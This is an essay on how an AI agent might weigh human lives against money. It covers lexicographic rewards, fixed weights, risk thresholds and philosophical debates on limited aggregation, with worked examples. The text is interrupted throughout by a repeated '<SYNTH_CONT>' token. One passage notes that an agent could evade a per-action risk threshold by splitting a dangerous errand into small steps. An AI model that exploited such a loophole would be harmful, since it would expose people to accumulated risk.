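An errand is a series of events, so the agent needs a value for each step. Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events don't affect which future is better. The agent then multiplies each reward by the probability that the rest of the errand is safe. If it collects a 20-euro discount and drives home with a 10 percent risk of killing someone, the discount adds 18 to the second entry. A death makes the whole errand as bad as any other errand with a death, so the discount no longer counts if someone dies.

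A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action for every situation. With a single reward and finitely many situations, some policy that never randomises is best from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same holds for lexicographic rewards, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones in every column. Their safety column doesn't meet this condition, because a death counts in full whenever it happens. For errands with a fixed maximum number of steps, working backwards from the last step gives the same result.

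Agents that face a cap on risk behave differently from agents that give lives strict priority. Suppose the risk of death is capped at one in a million. A fast road saves 20 euros at a risk of two in a million, and a slow road saves nothing but carries no risk. The best policy under the cap is to choose between them by tossing a coin, which saves an average of 10 euros and brings the average risk to exactly one in a million. An agent with strict priority always takes the slow road. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms, because capping risk violates independence as well as continuity.

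A cap of zero on risk would also make the agent take the slow road, but it rules out every option if they all carry some risk. Under strict priority, the agent still picks the least dangerous option.

Programs can already learn this way. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) present algorithms that maximise a first reward, then use a second to choose among the policies that do so, and continue down the list. They prove that these algorithms converge. Shakerinava and colleagues add that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice.

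### Ranked values and the agent's own goals

A designer can also give lives priority without using numbers. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes each value as a statement that a plan makes true or false, such as "the robot never does anything dangerous". The designer sorts the values into ranked sets, and the program compares two plans on a lower set only if they satisfy the same values in every higher set.

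This ranking also includes the agent's own goals, and Grandi and colleagues call their position in it the agent's *degree of morality*. In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger ranks first among the values, and avoiding annoyance ranks second.

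If the robot's degree of morality is 3, its goal of prompt delivery ranks last, so it asks instead of sounding its horn. If the degree is 2, perhaps because a surgeon urgently needs the blood, prompt delivery ranks above avoiding annoyance, and the robot sounds its horn unless it is near the operating theatre. Grandi and colleagues would not let this robot have a degree of 1, which would put its deliveries above people's safety. For the shopping agent, the same setting determines whether the discount ranks above or below the stranger's life.

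This approach makes the agent's choices easy to explain, because a single value or set of values always decides between two ranked plans. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with values that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees. Their model also assumes that the robot knows what each action will do, so it has no natural way to represent a 1 percent chance of saving someone.

How the program compares plans that save different people depends on which of two rules the designer picks. Under the first rule, a plan is better on a given set of values if it satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more. If one plan saves Anna and another saves Ben, neither is better, and the program never compares their discounts. The second rule counts satisfied values, so saving five people beats saving one. Saving Anna then ties with saving Ben, and a 20-euro discount can determine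 which of them lives. Any strict priority rule that counts lives equally and lets money break ties has this result, though it may seem callous.

### The Archimedean trap

Real numbers have the *Archimedean property*, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any given number. If every discount adds the same positive amount of utility, enough discounts are worth more than a life. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, extends this to things that can't be added together. Suppose there is an endless series of options, each significantly better than the last, and a further option significantly better than all of them. Real numbers cannot represent this ranking if "significantly better" always means a gap of at least some fixed positive size, because the numbers in the series would eventually exceed any number assigned to the further option.

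Under the earlier formula, *n*/(*n* + 999,999), each further discount adds less utility than the one before, so no number of discounts reaches the utility of the life. Alexander's argument therefore applies only if every discount adds at least some fixed positive amount, as it would if the millionth mattered as much as the first. That is plausible when each discount goes to a different shopper.

Alexander takes a medical example from other researchers, who wanted a program that plans cancer treatment to put avoiding a patient's death above everything else. An infinite penalty for death breaks the standard learning algorithms, so designers have to pick an arbitrary finite one. Alexander argues that choosing a large enough finite number doesn't solve the problem in general, using a task with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on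 the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th presses, and so on, doubling each time, and nothing on other presses.

Suppose the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000. After the 1,048,576th press of the blue button, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the same number of red presses would give a total reward of more than a million. The agent therefore switches to red, although no number of red rewards should outweigh a blue one, and a larger finite reward would only delay the switch.

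Alexander suggests rewarding agents with infinitesimals and infinite numbers, or telling them which results are better instead of giving numbers. Alexander also concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not produce artificial general intelligence. This doesn't follow from the mathematics alone, since a system might learn to handle tasks with infinite rewards without having received any in training.

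### When one number is enough

The finite reward fails in Alexander's task because the waits have no limit. If the agent could press the buttons only a thousand times, a reward of 1,000,000 would be more than enough. The shopping agent's designer can use the same idea to reproduce strict priority with a single number.

Give each option the score *wL* + *m*, where *L* is the expected number of lives saved, *m* is the number of discounts and *w* is the weight on lives. Let *M* be the largest possible difference in discounts between two options, and let *d* be the smallest non-zero difference in expected lives. An option that is better for lives gains at least *wd* from them and loses at most *M* in discounts. It therefore wins whenever

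w > M / d.

If two options save the same expected number of lives, the choice depends on the discounts, as it should. With *M* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.001, the weight on lives must exceed 1,000,000, because at exactly 1,000,000 an extra 0.001 expected lives would only tie with 1,000 discounts.

Within these limits, an agent with a weight of 1,000,001 makes the same choices as one that gives lives strict priority. Even someone who refuses every trade can therefore use a single utility scale for a limited set of options. But the weight doesn't measure how valuable a life is, because any larger weight would work too and the minimum weight depends on the options, doubling when *M* doubles.

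The difference shows when an option falls outside the limits. If the agent with a weight of 1,000,001 must choose between 500 discounts and a one-in-10,000 chance of saving a life, it scores the discounts at 500 and the rescue at about 100, so it takes the discounts. The designer could guard against this with an enormous weight, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. With a weight of 10¹⁷, "life only" and "both" get the same stored score, so the agent no longer prefers to collect the discount after a rescue.

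For some sets of options, no finite weight on lives gives the same choice as strict priority. Suppose that driving at speed *v* gains *bv* discounts and causes *cv*² expected deaths, with *b* and *c* both positive. Under strict priority, the agent stands still. If each life instead counts as much as *w* discounts, the score is *bv* − *wcv*², which is highest at *v* = *b*/(2*wc*), and this speed is above zero for every finite *w*. A large enough weight exists only if the ratio of discounts gained to expected lives lost has an upper limit, and here that ratio, *b*/(*cv*), grows without limit as *v* approaches zero.

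Engineers can still approximate strict priority on a single scale. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) proposes a single cost function that reproduces a strict ranking of driving rules in the limit, and two algorithms that move step by step towards decisions that satisfy as many important rules as possible.

#### Computing a sufficient weight

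The bound *M*/*d* can be higher than necessary, because it combines the largest gain in discounts with the smallest loss of life, even if no single option has both. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) finds smaller weights by considering only the available trades. It proves that for any decision process with finitely many states and actions, and any lexicographic ranking of its objectives, there are positive weights whose best policies also obey the ranking.

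For two objectives, let π be a policy that does as well as possible on the higher one, and let ρ be any policy that does worse. The weight on the higher objective only has to exceed the largest value, over all such ρ and all starting states, of

(V_low(ρ) − V_low(π)) / (V_high(π) − V_high(ρ)),

where *V* is the total reward a policy can expect. The top of the fraction is what the agent gains on the lower objective by switching to ρ, and the bottom is what it gives up on the higher one. With three or more objectives, one first combines the lower ones into a single reward and then repeats the step.

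Members of the same team earlier worked through a small example. An agent on its way to a destination finds rubbish in its path. It can throw the rubbish aside and risk hitting someone, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The table shows the expected rewards of the three policies that matter, and each policy's total when civility has a weight of 5, 6 or 8.

| Policy | Own goal | Civility | Weight 5 | Weight 6 | Weight 8 |
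|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it anywhere | 4.67 | −0.50 | **2.17** | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 2.03 | **2.15** | 2.39 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.03 | **2.51** |

Compared with using the bin, merely avoiding the other person gains 0.84 for the agent's own goal and loses 0.12 in civility, a ratio of 7. Throwing the rubbish anywhere gains 4.08 and loses 0.74, a ratio of about 5.5. The weight on civility therefore has to exceed 7. The cautious bound would have required a weight above 4.08/0.12, or 34.

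For larger problems, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first compute the policies that are best for at least one set of positive weights. They pick the one that is best under the ranking, then use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to find the smallest weights that also make it best. They want small weights because they assume the designer must give something up to reward an agent. Their method handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

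In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) also apply their method to a simulated car with three values: safety, comfort and "achievement", the car's own goal of completing its journey. The designer is not allowed to rank achievement first. The researchers report that the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values. The method guarantees that the car follows the ranking it is given, but people still have to justify that ranking.

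### The objection from small risks

Under strict priority, money matters only when two options are exactly equal for lives, which almost never happens. A longer walk to a cheaper shop slightly raises the chance that the agent will knock someone over. If the walk adds one in a billion to the risk of a death, the agent must choose the nearer shop, even when the further one is 500 euros cheaper. Staying at home may be safer still, and patrolling the streets for people who have collapsed might be better than either.

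The First Law of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots forbids them to harm a human or let one come to harm. The computer scientist Peter Norvig pointed out that if this law had strict priority, the other two laws would never affect a robot's behaviour, because every decision would be settled by some tiny effect on human safety.

Michael Huemer developed the objection in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). He argued that theories with strict priorities risk becoming irrelevant to practical decisions, becoming absurdly demanding, or permitting each of two actions but not both together. His argument applies to an ordinary trip to the shops, so it doesn't depend on enormous numbers the way examples with a death and a million discounts do.

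A defender could accept that the agent should always minimise deaths and point out that money can buy safety. If spending 10 million euros on crash barriers prevents one death, 20 euros spent that way prevents two millionths of a death. An agent that gave its savings to road safety should then take the discount over a one-in-a-million chance of saving the stranger, because lives come first. The cost of saving lives elsewhere gives the agent a usable exchange rate, but the discount is then valuable only as a means of saving lives. If the owner wants to spend the 20 euros on lunch, the discount again counts for nothing against even the smallest risk to life.

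#### Ignoring risks below a threshold

Most people ignore tiny risks. A designer could tell the agent to treat any risk of death below one in a million as zero and to give lives strict priority above that level. The agent could then go to the shop and would still stop for the stranger.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against thresholds of this kind in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop the skier is to shoot. On the absolutist view they discuss, killing an innocent person is always wrong, but shooting a skier who intends to kill the ten is permissible. Nobody is certain what the skier intends, so an absolutist who accepts a threshold may shoot if the probability that the skier is innocent is low enough.

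Jackson and Smith then add a second skier, who threatens another ten people. Each skier's probability of innocence is just below the threshold, so each shot is permissible. But the probability that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so shooting both is impermissible. For example, if the threshold is 5 percent and each skier has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84 percent.

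The shopping agent has the same problem. If each trip carries a risk of 0.9 in a million, every trip is below the threshold. But a thousand trips together carry a risk of about 900 in a million, which no amount of money could justify if the agent assessed them as one plan. Whether the agent may make the trips therefore depends on whether it treats them as one action or many, and it could evade the priority of lives by splitting a dangerous errand into small enough steps.

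Applying the threshold to the agent's whole working life would prevent this. Each trip then uses up part of the allowed risk, and once none is left, the agent must refuse a trip that is no more dangerous than its first. The designer also has to decide whether each agent gets its own limit. If each does, a million agents that stay just below a lifetime limit of one in a thousand can be expected to kill almost a thousand people.

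#### Allowing some slack

Some researchers relax the first objective instead. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib that allows each objective an acceptable amount of slack. The shopping agent would find the lowest achievable risk of death, keep only the options whose risk is within a set margin of it, and choose the cheapest. It could then save money even when no option is free of risk.

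Slack can make the agent's choices inconsistent, however. Suppose the allowed slack is a risk of one in a million.

| Option | Added risk of a death | Discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Near shop | 0.9 in a million | 1 |
| Far shop | 1.8 in a million | 2 |

With all three options available, the far shop's risk exceeds the minimum by more than the slack, so the agent chooses the near shop. If the agent can't stay at home, the minimum rises to 0.9 in a million, the far shop's risk falls within the slack, and the agent goes there. Removing an option the agent would not have chosen reverses its choice between the other two. The risks allowed by the slack also accumulate, as ignored risks do. An agent that uses all the slack in each of a thousand decisions can add a risk of about one in a thousand.

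The designer could instead let the agent trade the two goods at a rate that strongly favours safety. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes an experiment with BreakableBottles, a toy problem for testing whether an agent avoids unwanted side effects. An agent with a conservative but flexible trade-off between alignment and performance solved it faster than one that first had to reach a set level of alignment. Speed on one toy problem is weak evidence about which rule is right, but it suggests that strict rules can slow an agent down.

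#### Counting each person's risk separately

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend thresholds in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), a reply to Jackson and Smith. They argue that moral constraints protect people as separate individuals, so we should consider separately how likely each skier is to be innocent. If each probability is low enough, one may shoot both. On their view, the 7.84 percent chance that at least one is innocent doesn't make shooting both impermissible, because it is not a risk of wronging any particular person.

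This defence answers the puzzle about pairs well, and it fits how many people think about traffic. A delivery company may expose a million people to a tiny risk each, but it may not run over one of them to save time. Respect for individuals also gives the agent a reason to add up repeated risks to the same person. If the agent passes one neighbour's door 10,000 times, and each trip adds 0.9 in a million to that neighbour's risk of death, the neighbour faces a total risk of about 0.9 percent.

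The defence is also unavailable to an agent that ranks outcomes by expected lives, because that total adds up everyone's risks. Its designer would have to replace the lives column with a separate limit on the risk of death the agent may impose on each person. Suppose the limit is one in a million and a fleet of agents exposes 10 million people to a risk of 0.9 in a million each. The fleet stays within the limit for everyone, but about nine people are expected to die for the discounts. A designer who accepts this but refuses to let one known stranger die for the same savings has to explain why small risks to many people don't add up to a claim as strong as the stranger's.

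## Adding up only claims of similar weight

In a well-known case from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), many small claims seem unable to outweigh one large one. Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a worker named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to go off the air for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones now, however many people are watching.

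On Scanlon's view, we must be able to justify a moral principle to each person separately. If the station waits until the match ends to help Jones, he can complain of an hour of agony. If it interrupts the broadcast to help him, each viewer can complain only of missing 15 minutes of football, and that complaint gets no stronger because a million others share it. A shopper who loses a discount because an agent stops to save a stranger is in the same position as a viewer.

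But numbers must sometimes matter. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds it implausible that we should save one person from death if we could save a billion people from paralysis instead. To allow for such cases, Scanlon proposed counting the people on each side when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one, and otherwise just preventing the larger one. Philosophers call this kind of view *limited aggregation*. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that his treatment of it was "the part that seemed to me least satisfactory" in the book.

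### From one death to many headaches

It is hard to draw a line between harms that count against a death and harms that don't, because harms vary so gradually. Norcross used this fact in *Comparing Harms* to argue that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, presents a version of the argument that comes from Dale Dorsey, who rejects its conclusion. It has four premises:

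- *Badness*: a headache is bad.
- *Aggregation*: one can add up bad things that happen to different people.
- *Small steps*: for every bad thing, there is a lesser one such that enough instances of it are worse. (Dorsey calls this "continuity", but it has nothing to do with gambles.)
- *Transitivity*, as before: if one harm is worse than a second, which is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.

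Dorsey's chain starts with the premature death of a young person. It passes through serious migraines on seven days a week, then six, then five, and ends with a barely noticeable headache that lasts one minute. Suppose it is worse for ten people to have migraines six days a week than for one person to have them every day, and worse still for a hundred people to have them five days a week. By transitivity, the hundred people's migraines are worse than the one person's. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a vast number of one-minute headaches is worse than one death. A few more links would extend this conclusion to enough people losing 20 euros.

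John Broome pointed out that the harms in an endless chain could become milder by ever smaller amounts without becoming as mild as a headache, just as 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on never reach 1. The argument therefore needs a finite chain that ends in headaches, such as Dorsey's.

#### What a finite chain shows

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz worked out what follows from such a chain in *Millian Superiorities* (2005). They call one good *superior* to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. They call it *weakly superior* if some number of units of it is better than any number of units of the other. Preventing a harm can count as a good here.

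They show that if "at least as good as" is complete and transitive, then in any finite sequence of goods whose first member is weakly superior to its last, at least one member is weakly superior to the next. If none were, then for any number of units of one good, some number of units of the next would be at least as good. By transitivity, for any number of units of the first good, some number of units of the last would also be at least as good, so the first would not be weakly superior to the last.

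With full superiority, however, the first good can be superior to the last even though no good in the sequence is superior to the next. Suppose preventing a death has a value of 1,000, preventing each broken leg adds 10, and preventing *n* headaches has a value of 900*n*/(*n* + 899).

- Preventing 101 broken legs is better than preventing one death.
- Preventing 11 headaches is better than preventing one broken leg.
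- Preventing any number of headaches has a value below 900, so it is always worse than preventing one death.

These values satisfy the small-steps premise for both steps, and they are transitive, but no number of headaches outweighs the death. Dorsey's conclusion therefore does not follow from his premises. He must also assume that for any *number* of one harm, some number of the next is worse. That follows if harms to different people add up, since 11 headaches for each of 90 broken legs makes 990 headaches. Someone who denies that headaches add up like this can resist the argument.

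The theorem specifies the drawback of this escape. With the values above, preventing 80,012 headaches is better than preventing 89 broken legs, but no number of headaches outweighs 90 broken legs. Anyone who keeps completeness and transitivity must accept a break like this somewhere in the chain. It is odd that the 90th leg makes such a difference, but it would be odder if one broken leg outweighed any number of slightly milder fractures.

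Dorsey accepts the more extreme kind of break. He holds that any harm that interferes with someone's major life plans is worse than any number of harms that don't. Schönherr objects with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist. Ann can give Bob headaches that only trombone noise triggers, so that he takes up the flute, his second choice, instead. Or she can give everyone headaches just short of interfering with their most important plans. It seems clear that Ann should choose Bob's headaches, even though only his interfere with a life plan.

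#### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin accepts trade-offs between similar harms but denies that they add up to a trade-off between very different ones. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), he argues that "all things considered better than" may not be transitive, because the factors that matter depend on which outcomes we compare. The number of people affected matters much less when we compare quadriplegia with nosebleeds than when we compare two kinds of migraine.

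Temkin's view fits most people's judgements about individual pairs. But if a death is worse than any number of headaches and the chain of small steps also holds, the outcomes form a circle in which each is worse than the next. No utility function can represent this circle, even on an ordinal scale, because each outcome would need a lower number than the next all the way round. Someone willing to pay one euro for each improvement could go round the circle forever, paying at every step.

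### Counting only relevant claims

Other defenders of limited aggregation avoid this conclusion about which outcomes are better, and ask only whom we should help. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a procedure. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it. Two claims compete if nobody can satisfy both. To choose between options, the agent does the following:

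1. Find the strongest claim.
2. Discard every claim that is too weak relative to the strongest claim it competes with.
3. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims that each option satisfies, and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a claim to life has a strength of 1,000,000, a claim to keep a leg 500,000, and each shopper's claim to a discount 1. For illustration, let a claim count only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

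| Option 1 | Option 2 | Totals, counting every claim | Totals, counting relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life | A million discounts | 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 and 0 |
| One life | One leg and a million discounts | 1,000,000 and 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 and 500,000 |
| One life | Three legs | 1,000,000 and 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 and 1,500,000 |
| One life | Another life and a discount | 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 | 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 |

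The agent saves the life in the first two cases, even though ordinary addition would give a tie in the first and favour the leg and the discounts in the second. In the third case it saves the legs, which strict priority for lives would forbid. In the fourth it doesn't let a discount decide who lives, whereas strict priority would. Frances Kamm, who also defends limited aggregation, argues that benefits as small as curing a sore throat shouldn't break a tie between two lives.

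#### Where to draw the line

The cut-off of one tenth has no independent justification. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) offers a different test, based on the idea that people may favour their own interests to some extent. A claim counts only if, in a one-to-one comparison, its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Someone who will become paraplegic without treatment may spend their own money on it instead of saving a stranger's life, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a mild headache. If we extend the test from health to money, nobody may let a stranger die to save 20 euros either, so discounts don't count against a life.

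Many people's judgements fit this pattern. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9 percent said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a young adult's life, but that preventing headaches never could. Another 31.2 percent said neither could, and 4.1 percent said both could. Voorhoeve cautions that people with an interest in the question were probably overrepresented.

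Schönherr doubts that the test explains what an official should do. Suppose an official can save one person's arm or another person's life. Even if the first person may favour their own arm, they can agree that the official should save the life, since it isn't the official's arm. Their permission to favour themselves is therefore a poor reason for a neutral official to count the arm. This objection weakens Voorhoeve's case for counting some claims more than his case for excluding others. If even the shopper would have to give up the discount to save the stranger, the official can easily justify ignoring the discount to that shopper.

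John Halstead raises a related worry, that defenders have adjusted the view to produce the verdicts they wanted. Voorhoeve answers that it is normal in moral philosophy to look for principles that explain our confident judgements and also fit deeper ideals. This defence is fair if the principles don't produce worse verdicts in new cases.

### When groups contain different claims

Tomlin looked for such cases. He assumed that mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and severe impairment to death, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. For example, a claim to avoid death might have a strength of 100, a claim to avoid severe impairment 10.1, and a claim to avoid mild impairment 1.1, with the cut-off still at one tenth.

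Offered a choice between saving 10 people from severe impairment and 100 from mild impairment, the agent saves the 100, because their claims total 110 and the claims of the 10 total 101. If the option of saving one person from death is added, the claims against mild impairment no longer count, and the agent saves the 10, because their total of 101 exceeds the one person's claim of 100. The new option reverses the choice between the other two without being chosen itself. An agent that assigns each option a fixed number and picks the highest cannot behave this way.

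Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that the new option changes what it means to save the 100, because doing so would now disrespect the dying person by putting trivial claims ahead of their life. If we describe the result as "saving the 100 while leaving someone to die", it is a different outcome from merely saving the 100 and can have a different utility. Tomlin finds this reply convincing. The drawback for a designer is that the agent can't evaluate an outcome without knowing what else it could have done.

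#### Which claim sets the standard

Tomlin's main objection is that Voorhoeve's second step is ambiguous when a group contains claims of different strengths. The agent might compare each claim with the strongest claim in the other group or with the strongest claim overall, and both readings have strange results. The first two rows of the table use the first reading, and the last two use the second.

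| Group A | Group B | Relevant totals | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 10 severe | 100 and 101 | B |
| 1 death, 1 mild | 10 severe, 1 billion mild | 101.1 and 101 | A |
| 100 mild | 10 severe | 110 and 101 | A |
| 100 mild, 1 death | 10 severe | 100 and 101 | B |

In the second row, one person with a mild impairment joins group A and a billion such people join group B, but the choice switches from B to A. This is because the mild claim in group A competes only with severe impairments and so counts, while the billion in group B compete with a death and so don't.

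Tomlin imagines the last two rows as messages to a lifeboat crew. The crew is on its way to group A when it learns that the group also includes someone who is dying. Its ethics adviser tells it to turn around, because the dying person's claim makes the 100 mild claims irrelevant and is slightly weaker than the ten severe claims combined. The respect-based reply doesn't help, since turning around leaves the dying person to die.

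Tomlin tries other ways of setting the standard and doubts that any will work. If each group sets the standard for the other, equal claims can get unequal treatment. If one standard applies to everyone, adding a claim to a group can make the group less worth saving. Tomlin had accepted this kind of limited aggregation before finding these cases, and concludes that we must either add up all claims or find a better version of the view.

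#### Matching claims

One possible repair is to compare claims in stages. The agent checks whether enough relevant claims on the other side match the strongest claim. If so, it sets the matched claims aside and moves on to the next strongest. Van Gils calls a version of this "sequential claims-matching". The lifeboat crew would then save group A. Matching the death takes all ten severe claims, because nine are worth only 90.9. That leaves group B with a surplus of at most 1, which the 100 mild claims easily outweigh.

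Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every version of limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. In *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, Hart (2025) sets out the dilemma using hospital wards. Hart ranks four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two claims at one level match one claim at the level above, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels higher.

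Ward A has one dying patient, and ward B has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger. Losing a finger is too minor to count against a death, so a hospital should help ward A. Then 100 patients who will each lose a limb arrive in ward A, and five arrive in ward B. If the hospital first compares the death with the five lost limbs in ward B, the limbs outweigh it, since four would have been enough. The 1,000 fingers then easily outweigh the 100 limbs in ward A, so the hospital switches to ward B, even though ward A gained 20 times as many of these new patients.

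Hart agrees that this verdict would be devastating, but says a better matching rule avoids it. Under this rule, the hospital matches each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The five limbs in ward B then match five of the 100 limbs in ward A. Nothing relevant is left to match the death, so ward A still takes priority.

Horton's other problem concerns merging wards. Consider two separate choices:

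- One death or five lost limbs: help the five.
- One hundred paraplegias or 1,000 lost fingers: help the 1,000, since 400 fingers would match the paraplegias.

Suppose the hospital merges the two losing groups into one ward and the two winning groups into another. Hart's rule matches the limbs with paraplegias, which leaves the death unmatched, so the ward made up of the losing groups wins.

Hart shows that no limited aggregationist can avoid this kind of reversal. One can also split the merged choice into a death against 1,000 fingers, and 100 paraplegias against five limbs. Limited aggregation then favours preventing the death and the paraplegias. The two splits support opposite verdicts, so the hospital goes against one of them whichever merged ward it helps. Hart accepts this and argues that values often interact. For example, a bookend is worth more with its pair, and a team of better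 players can lose to a team that plays well together.

Horton develops the point with an example in which someone can press one button in each of two pairs, which represent the two original choices. If their arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, they should make the choices separately and save the limbs and the fingers. If their arms were slightly longer, they could press two buttons together and prevent the death and the paraplegias instead. Hart answers that timing is irrelevant, and that the choices form one decision only if pressing a button in one pair restricts which button they can press in the other.

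This removes the dependence on arm length, but the choice still depends on which combinations are available. With independent buttons, there are four combinations, and Hart's agent saves the limbs and the fingers. If a wiring fault removes the two mixed combinations, the agent instead prevents the death and the paraplegias, even though it wouldn't have chosen either of the missing combinations. Hart can consistently say that the wiring affects which claims compete, but a machine's designer would have to specify where each decision begins and ends before the machine could add up any claims.

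### Budgets, risks and repeated choices

Most spending decisions don't set one fixed group against another. Tomlin gives the example of a hospital with $1 million. Two people need life-saving operations that cost $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills that cost a tenth of a cent each. The hospital can help any two of these people together, so no two claims compete in Voorhoeve's sense, and his procedure discards none of them.

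Comparing every claim with the strongest claim under consideration would solve this case but cause problems in others. Suppose the hospital can save a dying patient very cheaply and must spend the rest of its budget on either a few costly treatments for severe impairment or many cheap ones for mild impairment. The amended rule ignores the mild impairments because of the dying patient, even though the hospital will save that patient anyway. A shopping agent with a budget faces the same kind of problem.

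*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) discusses a difficulty Derek Parfit raised about repeating a choice. Suppose we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. Now suppose a community of just over a million people makes this choice once in favour of each member. Everyone gains a year but misses out on about a million minutes, or nearly two years, so a rule meant to protect individuals leaves each of them worse off.

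Parfit's argument works because the minutes add up to more than a year within each person's own life. Discounts don't add up to a life. If each of a million people needed rescuing once, and each rescue cost everyone else a 20-euro discount, then without any rescues each person would keep about 20 million euros but die. In any case, Tomlin suggests that defenders of limited aggregation could apply it to a whole policy instead of to each decision. Parfit's community would then count the two years that each member loses under its policy.

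Risk makes the objection stronger. Suppose one of a million shoppers will collapse today, nobody knows who, and each shopper can save $20 if no agent stops to help. At the Department of Transportation's rate for reducing risk, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $14.20, less than the saving, so each shopper has reason to favour the scheme in advance. Once someone collapses, however, that person's claim competes only with discounts, so limited aggregation requires an agent to stop, and the agents must abandon a plan they were right to accept.

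Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) attacks limited aggregation with cases that combine risk and several decisions. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) replies that similar arguments apply even without risk, so limited aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about how choices should fit together over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with common views about when people may favour themselves. The reply is persuasive in the shoppers' case, because someone who breaks off a profitable plan to help a person in front of them has not obviously reasoned badly, even if everyone would have preferred the plan beforehand.

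A designer also has to decide whether the strength of a claim depends on a person's risk or on what eventually happens to them. A *Summary* of Emma J. Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* describes a choice between saving ten people from near-certain death and removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people. Removing the risk would prevent 100 deaths on average. But if strength depends on risk, each of the 100 million has a claim too weak to count against near-certain death, so limited aggregation favours saving the ten.

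Counting the deaths that would eventually happen gives the more plausible result here, but it brings back the problem strict priority has with small risks. A large delivery service will almost certainly kill someone eventually. If that future victim has a full claim to life, no number of discounts or minor conveniences can count against it, and the service has to shut down unless its deliveries also prevent serious harm.

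### An early program that compares closeness

MoralDM, the program with a model of sacred values, uses closeness for a different purpose. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, presented it in 2008 as a model of how people answer moral dilemmas. The program translates a dilemma from simplified English into logic, adds up the utility of each option's consequences, and asks whether the two totals, *A* and *B*, are close. They are close if

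|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|),

where *k* is between 0 and 1 and the vertical bars mean that one ignores a minus sign. A larger *k* makes more pairs of totals close, so the program is less sensitive to quantity. MoralDM starts with *k* = 1 − |*A*/*B*|, then raises it by an amount ε if a sacred value is at stake and lowers it if not.

When no sacred value is at stake, the program chooses the option with the higher utility. When a sacred value is at stake and the options' total utilities are close, it chooses the option that doesn't violate that value. If the totals are an order of magnitude apart, it again chooses the option with the higher utility.

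In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Redirecting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. MoralDM gives redirecting the convoy a utility of 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing a utility of 100 − 1,000 = −900. The initial *k* is 1 − |900/−900| = 0. Causing deaths violates a sacred value, so the program adds ε = 1, which raises *k* to 1. Dehghani and colleagues report that the totals are then close, and the program does not redirect the convoy. Participants in the original experiment also tended not to redirect it.

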